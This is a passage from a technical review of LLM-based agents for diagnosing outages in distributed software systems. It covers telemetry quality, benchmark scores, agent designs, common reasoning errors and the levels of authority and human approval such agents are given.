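When the two are combined, the model may get no information about a component that the detector left out. GALA, another earlier system, first ranks candidates statistically and then uses language models to reassess the list. When Gopal and Krishnan rebuilt its first stage, the right component was on the list in only 14 of 70 cases, and a better language model could not have fixed the rest by reordering the list. The list included only single running copies of services, while 51 of the faults were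 in whole services or the machines underneath them.

### Completeness, fidelity and timeliness

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three ways telemetry can fall short. Completeness is how much of what happened the records cover, and sampling, missing instrumentation and omitted logs reduce it. Fidelity is how accurately the records describe what they cover, and clock differences, averaging and an outdated service map reduce it. Timeliness is whether the evidence arrives before somebody has to make a decision. The next three cases are invented variations on the payment incident.

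Trace sampling can discard the evidence of a fault. Suppose a fault affects only 30 orders, all paid by gift card, and the tracing software keeps one request in a hundred at random. The chance that it keeps none of the 30 is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. In that case, the agent retrieves the gift-card traces, finds only normal ones, and rules out payment as the cause. It reasoned properly from the traces it had, but the sample was too small to support the conclusion.

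**Skewed clocks.** The payment service pauses at 14:27:39, and checkout's call to it times out at 14:27:41. The clock on payment's machine is five seconds fast, so the pause is recorded at 14:27:44, three seconds after the timeout it caused. An agent that looks for the earliest abnormal event will blame checkout.

A record that arrives late can mislead the agent. For example, a deployment system copies its history to the agent's database every hour, on the hour, and the 14:00 release just misses the copy. At 14:35 the agent looks for recent releases, finds none, and recommends more servers. By the time the record arrives at 15:00, the team has spent twenty minutes on the wrong repair.

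In each case the agent had no sign that anything was wrong with its data. Missing records are especially misleading because they can make a service look healthy. A service under heavy load may stop sending logs, and its error count then drops to zero, just as it would after a recovery. A service that has never logged errors will show zero errors in every incident. Abundant records can also bias the agent. Zhao and colleagues note that a well-instrumented component produces more evidence of every kind, so an agent may suspect it more than a component that reports almost nothing.

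Whole types of fault can be missing from one kind of telemetry. Gopal and Krishnan tested RCLAgent on 70 cases, in which 26 of the faults were in machines. Machines do not produce trace spans, so an agent that relies mainly on traces, as RCLAgent does, cannot observe these faults directly, however many traces it reads.

Zhao and colleagues propose that agents keep an "observation ledger". For each query, the agent records the hypothesis it was testing, the time period, the source's version, the cost, and whether the returned data was complete. The agent can then distinguish "no errors between 14:00 and 14:30, all eight copies reporting" from "no errors, three of eight copies reporting". In the second case, it should run another query or refer the question to an engineer. This requires the telemetry system to track what it failed to collect, which many systems do not do.

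### Tying a claim to its record

"Payment was running out of memory" is a claim that nobody can check without knowing which copies of the service it refers to, when, and compared with what. Zhao and colleagues use the word grounding for attaching a claim to a component, a version, a period, a normal level for comparison and a source. In their architecture, this is the job of the evidence plane. For the payment incident, a grounded fact might look like this:

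```
component    payment, all 8 copies
signal       memory in use
period       14:00–14:30
value        rose from 41% to 93%
baseline     38–44% at this hour on the last five weekdays
version      payment 5.2, released 14:00
source       metric query 2, with a link to the full readings
confidence   high, no readings missing
```

The period matters because "memory is at 41%" was true at 14:00 but badly wrong by 14:30. The version matters because the baseline comes from the previous release, and a new release might use more memory for a harmless reason. An engineer or a second program can use the source to rerun the query and see what the summary left out.

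He and Yu give a short, elementary proof that a summary of a stream of records can answer every possible question about the stream only if it keeps all the information. Suppose a summarising method R produces the same summary for two different streams, E₁ and E₂, so that R(E₁) = R(E₂). Anyone who has only the summary must give the same answer for both streams when asked whether the stream was E₁, but the right answer is yes for one and no for the other. Summaries can still be useful, since most incidents raise only a few questions. But nobody knows in advance which questions an incident will raise, which is a good reason to keep the original records and link to them.

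Links also help reviewers tell a diagnosis from a lucky guess. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark that grades both answers and the evidence behind them, reports that the successor to OpenRCA found a large share of correct identifications had no proper grounding. Bilal and colleagues would treat the agent's record of its queries as an output in its own right. A reviewer could then judge whether the queries distinguished between competing explanations and whether they justify the proposed repair.

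A citation does not prove a claim, because the cited reading may be real and still fit several causes. Zhao and colleagues warn that an expert may accept a recommendation because the cited records look familiar, even if the agent never collected the evidence against it.

### How far diagnosis gets on recorded telemetry

Gopal and Krishnan wanted to know whether agents fail because the evidence is missing or because they misuse it. They worked mainly with the part of OpenRCA called Market, which records two separate deployments of an online shop. Market's failures come from fault injection, which means breaking a system on purpose so that the true cause is known, so they are "real-world" only in a limited sense. The agent ran on GPT-5.2. For each half-hour window, it had to give some combination of the faulty component, the type of fault and the time it began. A case counted as solved only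 if every requested part was right, with the time correct to within a minute.

They then audited the agent's answers on the first deployment. A second agent received the correct answer and searched the telemetry for a chain of evidence leading to it. The faulty component had abnormal metric readings in 69 of the 70 cases, and in 65 of them some of those readings fell within a minute of the true start. The audit divided the errors as follows:

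| Part of the answer | Correct | Wrong, though evidence was present | Wrong, and no evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Type of fault | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Start time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

By this count, missing data explains few of the failures. The audit probably understates its role, however, because it was done with the answers known, which makes supporting evidence much easier to find. Two site reliability engineers mostly agreed with the audit on a sample of 30 items, but they had also seen the answers. These results support the conclusion that relevant readings were almost always present, but not that a good engineer could have found the cause from them.

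An agent can reduce telemetry further in its own reasoning, as one failure shows. The fault was heavy disk reading in a shipping service, which performed 8,338 reads amounting to 2,410 MB. The agent recorded this only as "very large fs reads" (file-system reads), but for another suspect, the checkout service, it recorded 431 reads and 15.5 MB. It never compared the two volumes, although the first was about 155 times the second. It blamed checkout because the shipping service's trouble had started later. When Gopal and Krishnan gave the agent a rule that this type of fault means sustained reading above 100 MB per measurement, it recorded both sets of numbers and identified the fault correctly. The rule added no telemetry, but it gave the agent a reason to keep the figures and a threshold to judge them against.

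They tested such rules more widely. From the audits of the first deployment, a language model extracted 158 rules about which readings indicate which fault, each citing specific evidence. They gave these to the agent for the 78 cases of the second deployment, which the rules had not drawn on:

| Rules given to the agent | Cases solved, of 78 | Full Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11 | 14.10% |
| written by a model from fault names and metric names alone | 15 | 19.23% |
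| written with an AI assistant from selected failures | 19 | 24.36% |
| extracted from the audits | 28 | 35.90% |

The gain from 11 to 28 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The extracted rules' lead over the other two sets did not, so it is suggestive at most. A plausible reason the rules written without telemetry did poorly is that 53 of their 180 citations were to metrics that never produced an abnormal reading in this data, compared with only 1 of 168 in the extracted rules.

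The agent's original instructions were to favour the component whose trouble began first, which is close to how many engineers think. Deleting that instruction raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 19 and reduced the typical error in the start time from 700 seconds to 34. Gopal and Krishnan suggest that the half-hour windows are the reason. On the first deployment, the median interval between faults was 26.6 minutes, so a window often opens while readings are still abnormal from the previous fault. An agent that favours the earliest anomaly then picks up the end of the previous incident instead. They compared single runs and did not test this explanation directly.

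The best combination, the extracted rules without the original step-by-step procedure, solved 33 of the 78 cases, or 42%. Current models are stronger than GPT-5.2 and would probably do better. A harder limit is that the rules depend on someone having diagnosed earlier failures correctly, and the two deployments shared the same services and types of fault. The share of faults that the agent named correctly rose from 25.0% to 57.1% for types with at least four earlier examples, but stayed at 12.5% for types with only one or two. An operations team is likely to have good rules for its common faults but few for the rare ones, where it needs the most help.

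### Telemetry designed for agents

Programmers have traditionally written logs for people to read. He and Yu propose "agent-native telemetry", in which programs emit compact records with fixed fields for an agent to use. Their format has four types of record. A transition records a change in a component's state, an observation records a measurement or the result of a check, a relation records that one component started or stopped depending on another, and a checkpoint lists the current state of everything a program tracks. Longer text, such as an error report, goes into separate storage, partly for security, and the agent fetches it only if needed.

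If two of payment's three copies crashed, the record would contain the component's name, the old state "Ready", the new state "Degraded", the figures 1 and 3, and the reason "CrashLoop". A program calculates an identifier for each set of field definitions from the set's contents, so changing a name or unit produces a new identifier. The reworded garbage collection message would no longer look like a change in behaviour.

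The larger change is that an agent can tell when records are missing. Each program numbers its records consecutively and links every batch to the one before. The collector separately stores the highest number it has received. When an agent runs a query, a checking program looks for breaks in the sequence and attaches a receipt marked "complete", "gap" if numbers are missing in the middle, "truncated" if the records stop before the highest stored number, or "tampered" if records were altered. He and Yu prove that if a query over a complete range returns nothing, then the instrumentation observed and accepted no such event in that period. With ordinary telemetry, an agent has to guess whether an empty result means that all was well.

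They tested a prototype on two demonstration applications with 120 injected faults. The figures below are averages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and false findings.

| | Ordinary structured logs | New format as plain rows | New format with a gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per incident | 34,180 | 11,460 | 3,820 |
| Queries per incident | 7.1 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
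| Time to name a cause | 184 s | 98 s | 46 s |
| F1 score | 0.867 | 0.902 | 0.953 |

The gateway in the last column is a program that keeps an up-to-date map of the system. When queried about a component, it returns the component's state, its neighbours and any failed checks. In He and Yu's example, the result for payment includes a field called "causal" that identifies the crashed copy. Because the gateway does part of the diagnosis before the model starts, the middle column is a better measure of the format itself. It shows a large saving in tokens and a modest gain in accuracy. Even the ordinary logs took up only about 3% of a million-token window, because the agents were already selecting what to read. The format therefore saves money and time, but it was not needed to make the data fit.

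The evidence for the receipts is stronger. He and Yu ran 60 queries about healthy services next to a failing one. Agents wrongly suspected the healthy service 26.7% of the time with conventional telemetry and never with the new format. In 30 further trials, He and Yu cut network connections, and the receipt showed a gap in 28 and a truncation in the other two.

A "complete" receipt covers only what the instrumentation records. If nobody programmed payment to report the size of its cache, a complete receipt with no cache events does not show that the cache stayed small. The proof also assumes that the programs which write and collect the records work correctly. The format would not explain what the readings mean, which is the knowledge Gopal and Krishnan's agent lacked. The practical obstacle is adoption, since developers would have to change how their programs report events, and a company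 cannot do that for software it buys. The models in the test date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at reading untidy logs, which would shrink the gain in accuracy, but they are no better able to detect that a record never arrived.

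## What counts as a correct diagnosis, and how often agents reach one

Published success rates for diagnosis agents range from about 11% to 90%. Models have improved, but much of the spread comes from what each test accepts as correct. A test that requires only the name of the faulty service is easier than one that also requires the type of fault and the minute it began. Few tests score the agent's explanation.

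### Component, kind of fault and mechanism

Zhang and colleagues divide root cause analysis into locating the failure, classifying it and writing a report on its cause. In the payment incident, the faulty component is the payment service, the kind of fault is memory exhaustion, and the mechanism is the full chain of cause and effect, from the unlimited cache in the 14:00 release to checkout's retries. Four invented answers would score as follows.

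| Agent's answer | Component | Kind of fault | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout's own retries overloaded it | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Payment has a slow network connection | right | wrong | wrong |
| Payment ran out of memory because more customers arrived | right | right | wrong |
| Payment ran out of memory because the 14:00 release has a cache without a size limit | right | right | right |

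An agent that blames the extra customers would pass most published tests, which check whether it named the right component and sometimes the right kind of fault. But an engineer who believed that diagnosis would add servers, and the cache would fill their memory too.

An agent can also explain the mechanism correctly and still be marked wrong. It might name payment-7, one running copy of the payment service, when the answer key lists "payment". Or it might date the fault to 14:10, when memory first looked abnormal, instead of 14:00. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the naming problem by replacing the name of each running copy with that of its parent service before scoring.

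Explanations are harder to mark than names. Zhao and colleagues list several things a marker could check, including whether the cited evidence is relevant, whether the account contradicts itself, whether the agent's confidence matches its accuracy, and whether engineers find the result useful. Some research on "root cause analysis" doesn't mark the explanations at all. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had models read five log lines, decide whether they were abnormal and write a one-sentence cause, but scored only the yes-or-no decision. Half of the 600 samples were abnormal, so a program that always answered "abnormal" would get an F1 score of 0.67. The better of their two main models averaged 0.644. Patel and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and report how often each model answers "abnormal" alongside its score.

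### Measures of accuracy

Most tests report top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the true cause is among the agent's first k suspects. With k = 1, the first answer has to be right. A pass rate is the share of runs that meet a test's full condition, such as the right component, fault type and start time together. A related figure, pass@k, gives the agent k separate runs at each case:

```
top-k accuracy = cases with the true cause among the first k suspects / all cases
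pass rate      = runs that meet the test's full condition / all runs
pass@k         = cases solved in at least one of k runs / all cases
```

Top-3 accuracy and pass@3 are easy to confuse. Top-3 accuracy counts a diagnosis as correct if the right cause is among three suspects listed by one investigation, and an engineer can check all three. Pass@3 counts it as correct if at least one of three investigations finds the right cause, but they may give three different answers, and an engineer has no answer key to show which one is right. Counting any success across several runs can give a much higher score than the average single run. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran one agent five times on each of 400 incidents. A single run named the right component 43.5% of the time on average, but at least one of the five runs did so in 62.3% of incidents.

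Agents' scores vary from run to run, so a single run is a noisy measurement. Bi and colleagues ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, three times on the same 90 cases with GPT-6 Luna, a mid-tier model. It scored 62%, 69% and 76%, a spread that could easily reverse the ranking of two designs. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, the three scores were within about a point of one another.

The number of possible answers also matters because it changes the odds of guessing correctly. A random guess has a 3.45% chance of being right in Bi and colleagues' typical case, and would have a 17% chance on a test with six candidate services.

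### Results on the main tests

OpenRCA, the set of 335 recorded failures from Microsoft and its partners, is among the strictest tests because a diagnosis with any wrong element gets no credit. The best model at the time of publication, Claude 3.5 with an agent built for the test, solved 38 failures (11.34%). *Beyond Microservices* (2026) interprets this result to mean that models could handle only the simplest cases.

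That result is now out of date. When Gopal and Krishnan ran the same agent with GPT-5.2, it solved 74 of the 335 failures, or 22%, across all three systems. The site LLM Stats lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9% on Microsoft's test. These runs may have used different set-ups, and the strongest current models are newer than those tested, so the scores are only a rough guide to progress.

Knowledge about the faults can matter as much as the model. Gopal and Krishnan cite RCAFlow, a 2026 system that turns troubleshooting documents into workflows. With the older DeepSeek-V3 model and a file of fault-handling rules, it solved about 39% of the full set, compared with about 12% without its knowledge base.

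A perfect score on OpenRCA may be impossible. In *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis*, Traversal points to gaps in the evidence for the labelled answers and argues that matching a label does not establish a cause. Traversal sells incident-investigation software, so it has an interest in the argument, but Gopal and Krishnan's audit gives the argument some support. For some of their agent's wrong answers, they found no evidence pointing to the correct one, most often when the answer concerned the type of fault.

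OpenRCA 2.0 (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. Its 500 cases record how each fault spread, step by step, as well as the final answer. According to Lu and colleagues, agents identified a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path from cause to symptom only 61.5% of the time. A test that scored only the service would count a correct answer as a success even when the agent had not followed such a path.

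AIOpsLab, also from Microsoft, lets an agent work on a running application with an injected fault, and scores detection, localisation, diagnosis and repair separately. On Microsoft's *Leaderboard*, Flash with GPT-4 detected every fault but located only 46% of them and diagnosed 36%. OpsAgent, also with GPT-4, had the best average, scoring 60% on localisation and 83% on diagnosis. Many of the percentages are multiples of one eleventh or one thirteenth, which suggests that each stage has about a dozen tasks and that a single task can move a score by eight or nine points. The models are also several generations old.

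IBM's ITBench includes Kubernetes incidents in which the agent has to read logs, trace dependencies and identify the faulty parts. *ITBench-AA* (May 2026), from Artificial Analysis and IBM, reported that every frontier model scored below 50% on these tasks.

Agents scored much higher on two tests from later in 2026. Lu and colleagues used 500 faults from RCABench, all in one train-ticket application, and agents only had to name the faulty service. Bi and colleagues assembled RCAtlas, a set of 90 cases from eight public data sets, including OpenRCA and ITBench. Agents had to name the faulty service, running copy or machine.

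| Test | What the agent must get right | Leading result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | every requested element | about 39% | DeepSeek-V3 with written rules |
| OpenRCA | every requested element | 34.9% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| AIOpsLab | faulty component | 60% (agent with the best overall average) | GPT-4 |
| ITBench-AA | faulty parts of a Kubernetes system | below 50% | frontier models of May 2026 |
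| RCABench | faulty service | 90.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| RCAtlas | faulty service, copy or machine | 88.9% | GPT-6.1 Sol |

The rows measure different things, so a score of 90% on RCABench cannot be compared directly with 39% on OpenRCA. RCLAgent, for example, named the right component in some OpenRCA cases but solved none of them, because each also required a fault type or a time, which it does not provide. On current evidence, a good agent with a recent model names the faulty component in a demonstration system nearly nine times in ten. The share of correct full diagnoses is lower, and researchers have measured it less often.

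### Written procedures or free investigation

Researchers disagree about how much of the investigation a developer should set in advance. Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built Flow-of-Action, an agent that follows standard operating procedures, written steps for handling a type of incident. They reported that it located 64.01% of faults, while a ReAct agent that chose its own steps located 35.50%.

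*EviRCA* (2026) makes a related case for structure. Free exploration is expensive and unstable because the model works through large volumes of raw telemetry over many steps. EviRCA therefore uses a fixed program to extract the evidence and leaves only the final reasoning to the model.

Bi and colleagues tested the opposite view in October 2026. They compared three simple harnesses (software that supplies a model with data and executes the steps it chooses) with five published agents and several statistical methods on the same 90 cases. The first harness, the SQL agent, lets the model write database queries over the telemetry. The second, Codex, lets it write and run any analysis code. The third uses fixed rules to select evidence and sends it to the model in a single call.

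| Method | Who decides what to examine | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | the model | 77.2% |
| SQL agent | the model | 72.8% |
| Single call | fixed rules | 65.3% |
| Flow-of-Action | written procedures and the model | 53.3% |
| RCAgent | the model, with fixed analysis stages | 49.3% |
| OpenRCA's own agent | a controller that never sees the data | 43.3% |
| NSigma | statistics only | 38.9% |
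| mABC | seven agents that vote | 15.6% |

The figures are averages over up to three mid-tier models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Codex and mABC each ran on only two of them. According to Bi and colleagues, *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) had already found that a general harness beat purpose-built agents on OpenRCA and another public test.

One of their cases shows how a fixed procedure can go wrong. In an online shop, a faulty setting meant that no running program was behind the inventory service's address, so every call to it failed. Inventory produced no errors because no requests reached it. The errors appeared in the cart service, which was making the calls. Flow-of-Action matched the incident to a generic procedure with no step for reading logs, and named cart as the cause in the first round. mABC followed the chain of calls but examined only services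 that were receiving calls, so it also stopped at cart. The SQL agent searched the logs for errors and found 1,291 lines about refused connections to inventory. It then checked inventory's traffic, which had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, and correctly named inventory.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Flow-of-Action. The original system chooses a procedure using the fault type given in an alert. Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type from every method because it would give away part of the answer. They also had to rebuild the system from its paper and write most of its procedures themselves, and a team with years of good runbooks might do better. On the 17 cases with the most kinds of telemetry, Flow-of-Action matched Codex at 70.6%. No one reran Flow-of-Action without its procedures, which would have tested their effect directly.

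Stronger models probably explain part of the change since 2025. Codex beat Flow-of-Action by about 15 points with GPT-6 Luna and by about 27 with the more capable DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This fits the idea that procedures compensate for a weak model but limit a strong one. However, the comparison covers only two models, both from 2026, and neither is as weak as the models for which designers wrote many of these procedures.

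Lu and colleagues found that accuracy also varied widely between agent designs running on the same model. They ran nine agents on Qwen3.5-Plus. Three general-purpose agents that investigate freely, including Anthropic's Claude Code, named the right service in 78% to 80% of cases. TaskWeaver, a general-purpose agent with a fixed plan, did so in 65%, and the five agents built for root cause analysis did so in 43% to 53%. Replacing Qwen with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised one of the first three agents from 79% to 90%, a smaller difference than the one between designs.

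The free agents in that study also read more text, about 1.5 million tokens or more per case compared with less than 0.8 million for the specialised ones, which may explain some of their lead. But in Bi and colleagues' tests, Codex averaged only 8.5 model calls per case, compared with 36 for Flow-of-Action, so taking more steps does not explain the lead in every study.

Gopal and Krishnan tested the effects of procedure and knowledge separately. Their agent solved 11 of 78 cases with a fixed five-step procedure in its instructions and 22 when only that procedure was removed, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gain from adding rules about what each fault looks like remained significant after that correction. RCAFlow performed far worse without its knowledge base, which also suggests that knowledge helps. It therefore seems better to give a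 capable model an organisation's knowledge as reference material than as steps it must follow. Bi and colleagues propose offering procedures as optional guidance but did not test this.

*EviRCA*'s objection about cost and stability is now weaker. Luna with Codex cost less than one cent per case, and GPT-6.1 Sol with the SQL agent took 45 seconds and got 85.6% right. Luna was unstable, solving about a third of the cases in some runs but not others, but with Sol that share fell to 7% or 8%. Bi and colleagues did not run EviRCA because it needs a hand-written adapter for each system. Their single-call harness also relies on fixed extraction, however, and repeating the call does not help when the extracted evidence lacks the decisive record. With Luna, this harness failed in all three runs on 26% of cases, compared with 14% to 16% for the two agents that chose their own evidence.

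### Correlation, cause and other reasoning failures

Two measurements are correlated if they tend to change together. The first causes the second only if changing the first would change the second. In the payment incident, errors and calls to payment rose together, but the extra calls were retries caused by the fault.

Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, said in his March 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that Claude makes a very similar mistake in practice. Claude's servers save intermediate results in a cache so that they do not have to process each prompt again for every new word. When this cache breaks, they have to redo a lot of that work. On the monitoring graph, requests roughly double when errors appear, and both later fall together. Each time Palcuie showed Claude such a graph, it concluded that demand had grown and recommended more servers, when the right response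 was to repair the cache.

Palcuie had corrected this six or seven times. He said that adding a note to Claude's instructions fixed this pattern, but that Claude still confuses correlation with cause in many other situations. He worries most about new engineers, who have not seen the outage before and will believe a confident answer. He also finds that Claude settles on a single root cause too quickly when it drafts incident reports, though an outage usually has several contributing causes, some of them in company history that the model has no information about. This is one engineer's experience, and Anthropic has released stronger models since, but the 2026 studies of reasoning failures describe similar errors.

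Lu and colleagues studied trajectories, the step-by-step records of an agent's messages, queries and results. They collected 5,000, one for each of 500 faults under ten combinations of agent and model. They also mapped the route each fault took from service to service. Two researchers then classified the errors in all 154 failed runs of one agent, 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with Qwen. A run can contain several errors. The table lists some of them, with invented examples from the payment incident.

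| Error | Example | Sonnet | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| does not test the claimed link between two services | blames payment without looking at checkout's calls to it | 54% | 68% |
| does not check the resources of a named component | never reads payment's memory use | 34% | 64% |
| treats silence as health | clears payment because it has stopped logging | 30% | 44% |
| trusts the most conspicuous signal | blames checkout because its delays are the longest | 42% | 33% |
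| misreads what a signal says about each side of a call | treats checkout's timeout as a fault in checkout | 86% | 62% |
| keeps an early theory despite contrary evidence | still blames customers after seeing that memory rose first | 28% | 35% |

Qwen more often failed to collect the evidence, while Sonnet more often collected it but misread it. Sonnet based 54% of its steps on the result of the previous query, compared with 25% for Qwen. Failed runs took more steps than successful ones. Longer causal chains were harder for Claude Code with Qwen, which fell from 89.5% when the fault was two links from the symptom to 57.1% at five links. The agent with Sonnet stayed above 85% at every distance.

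Even when agents reached the correct answer, their explanations were often incomplete. Lu and colleagues used F1 to score each explanation's list of affected services and its links showing which service affected which. In correctly solved cases, the best agents scored about 0.8 on the services but no more than 0.67 on the links. Sonnet found the right service more often than Qwen, but its links in solved cases were hardly better. An engineer told the right service by such an agent still has to work out part of how the failure spread.

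Other studies also examine more than the final answer. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six open-source models anomalies that a separate program had already extracted, so that failures would reflect reasoning rather than the volume of data. They catalogued 16 common errors, some of which predict a wrong final answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the full OpenRCA test with five models and found 12 types of failure. Gopal and Krishnan report that the most common types persisted in stronger models and that better prompts alone did not remove them.

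Some of these errors are preventable. Lu and colleagues built DiagGuard, an add-on that profiles the available data before the agent's first query, reminds the agent of evidence that agents often skip, and makes it reconcile its draft answer with what it has collected. On two tests not used in its design, DiagGuard raised accuracy in all fourteen combinations they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 points. The share of runs in which the agent failed to check a claimed link fell from 57.3% to 44.7%, but misreading what a signal meant did not become significantly less common (11.8% before, 13.6% after). Getting an agent to look at more evidence is apparently easier than getting it to interpret that evidence correctly.

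### What injected faults, replayed incidents and live use can show

Nearly all of the high scores above come from fault injection. Researchers know the true cause and can give every agent the same problem, which makes this the best way to compare designs. It does not show how an agent would handle faults that nobody thought to inject, or several causes at once. Bi and colleagues screened 542 published cases and rejected 194, most often because the system was already behaving abnormally before the fault or because the telemetry contained no evidence of the fault. They also cite audits in which simple rules, or guesses that used no telemetry, scored well on some tests. Lu and colleagues point out that the demonstration applications are open source, so models may know them from training.

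Replayed incidents are real ones from a company's records, so they have a realistic mix of causes, including bad releases and human mistakes, and their telemetry is as messy as it was at the time. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024) was an early test of this kind, using a ReAct agent and past incidents from a large IT company. Giving the agent the engineers' discussions of each incident did not significantly improve its results. The answer key in such a test is what the engineers concluded afterwards, which can be wrong. A replay also cannot show what would have happened if the agent had taken a new measurement or rolled back a release. In *ORCA-Bench*, Gong, Choi and colleagues try to get closer to real work with environments that imitate production on-call duty.

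Live use is the only setting where an agent faces incidents that nobody has solved yet. On New Year's Eve 2025, Palcuie used Claude to investigate server errors. Claude traced them to requests with exactly 22 images, found about 200 accounts sending them, then found about 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them still unused. It concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie said he would have filed the errors as an ordinary bug. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, another engineer describes asking Claude why roughly 44 automatic tests had not run. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a new feature that morning.

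Such accounts show that an agent can be useful under real conditions, but they do not show how often, because people are more likely to report striking successes.

Even a success rate measured in live use would not show whether an agent shortens incidents. When Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for such systems, they count deployment as proof that people use a system, not that outcomes improved. To measure the benefit, a company would have to compare similar incidents handled with and without the agent, including the time engineers lost to its wrong answers.

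## What agents may decide and do

A diagnosis changes nothing in a running system until a person or program acts on it. The harm from an agent's mistake therefore depends on the kind of decision it makes and whether anyone checks that decision before it takes effect.

### Six decisions and the cost of getting them wrong

Zhao and colleagues divide incident work into six stages, each ending in a different output. The last column lists invented errors from the payment incident.

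| Decision | Output | What an error might cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | whether the service is behaving abnormally, since when and how badly | customers sit at a frozen checkout and nobody knows, or an engineer wakes up for nothing |
| Triage | related alerts grouped into one incident, with a severity and a responsible team | the checkout team spends half an hour on healthy code |
| Localise | a ranked list of services, running copies or changes to suspect | the investigator reads the wrong logs |
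| Diagnose | an account of the mechanism, with evidence and remaining doubts | the team adds servers for customers who do not exist |
| Mitigate | a change, a plan for one, or a handover to a person | a needless restart cuts off payments in progress |
| Learn | an updated runbook, test or monitor | the runbook now recommends more servers, and the next responder follows it |

Errors in the first four decisions mostly cause delay, though they also affect later decisions. If triage leaves the payment alerts out of the incident, whoever localises the fault may never see them. An error in mitigation can break something that was working. An error in learning does no harm during the incident but recurs afterwards, possibly for years.

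Operators can mitigate an incident before they diagnose it, as Google's generic mitigations show. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent of the same name that, using GPT-4o, named the root cause in 34.6% of AIOpsLab's diagnosis problems but repaired the system in 69.2% of its mitigation problems. The two sets contain different problems, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, an agent's diagnosis score, whether high or low, is a poor guide to whether its repairs will work.

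### Authority levels

An agent's authority level is the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. Zhao and colleagues define five levels and set minimum safeguards for each.

| Level | What the system does by itself | In the payment incident | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | scores or ranks data that it receives | flags the memory curve | valid data, calibrated scores |
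| L1, copilot | retrieves, summarises and recommends | suggests a rollback from logs that an engineer chose | sources and stated uncertainty |
| L2, read-only investigator | chooses and runs its own queries | finds the cache setting and reports it | read-only tools, a budget, an audit record, a rule for stopping |
| L3, supervised operator | prepares a change and applies it once a person approves | queues the rollback until an engineer approves it | preview, approval, checks beforehand, a way back |
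| L4, bounded closed loop | investigates and applies reversible changes that people approved in advance | rolls back the release, then confirms that checkout has recovered | a fixed set of actions, a small trial first, checks afterwards, a kill switch |

A system's authority to act is separate from its skill. RCAgent, the Alibaba system that chooses all its own queries, is an L2 investigator and cannot restart anything. A ten-line script that restarts a program whenever its memory passes 90% acts without human approval, even though it cannot diagnose why memory is high.

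Bilal and colleagues make the same separation in a formula. They describe each rung of autonomy, A_k, as a set of tools and controls:

```
A_k = (read tools, write tools, gates)
```

The gates are checks that the agent cannot bypass, such as a policy rule or a human approval. Nothing in the brackets refers to the model, so installing a stronger model does not move an agent up a rung. Bilal and colleagues also separate permission to propose a change from permission to execute it, so an agent might be able to draft a new cache setting for payment but not apply it.

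One agent can have different levels of authority for different actions. It might restart a service without approval but ask before a rollback. Zhao and colleagues expect agents to gain higher authority this way, through many narrow permissions rather than as one operator that can do anything. They also think a promoted agent should return to read-only work if the telemetry loses coverage or the tools change, until the team has tested it again.

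L3 depends on the approver as well as the software. An engineer who approves every request in two seconds adds very little scrutiny, and Zhao and colleagues list short review times as a warning sign.

### What researchers have tested

To judge how well an agent's record supports its authority, Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence by the setting in which it was gathered.

| Grade | Setting | What it can establish |
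|---|---|---|
| E0 | a concept or untested design | that the design is feasible |
| E1 | a benchmark, including injected faults | which system is more accurate on those cases |
| E2 | real incidents replayed from records | accuracy on a realistic mix of faults, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | a user study, a trial alongside engineers, or deployment | that people use the system |
| E4 | a controlled comparison in production | that outcomes improved, and at what cost in side effects |

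The grade applies only to the part of a system that researchers tested. RCACopilot's data collection ran in production at Microsoft for years, but the researchers tested its language model's diagnoses on past incidents, so the production use does not prove those diagnoses correct.

Zhao and colleagues also audited 22 language-model systems found in a literature search that ran to August 2026. They classed each system by the strongest behaviour its developers had evaluated, and chose the higher level if the tests spanned two.

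| Level | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 14 | RCACopilot, mABC |
| L2 | 6 | RCAgent, Flash, Flow-of-Action |
| L3 | none | |
| L4 | 2 | Nissist, STRATUS |

None of the 22 has E4 evidence. Twelve report some E3 evidence, mostly about advice or investigation. Twelve work on diagnosis, four on mitigation, and none on learning.

Some of these placements are debatable. mABC's scheduler requests new data during the incident, which would make it L2, and Nissist arguably belongs lower. Neither change would affect the main finding, that there is less evidence about agents with more authority. One reason, according to Zhao and colleagues, is that testing an agent that makes changes in production exposes real customers to the errors the test is supposed to measure. Bilal and colleagues, whose review also covers computer networks, likewise found the evidence comparatively strong for read-only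 help and much less complete for systems that make changes.

### Nissist

Microsoft's service teams write troubleshooting guides for their on-call engineers. *Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among about 1,000 serious incidents, those with a guide took 60% less time to mitigate on average. Teams probably write guides for the problems they understand best, so the guides may not account for the whole difference. The guides are also often badly organised or out of date, and one procedure may be spread across several.

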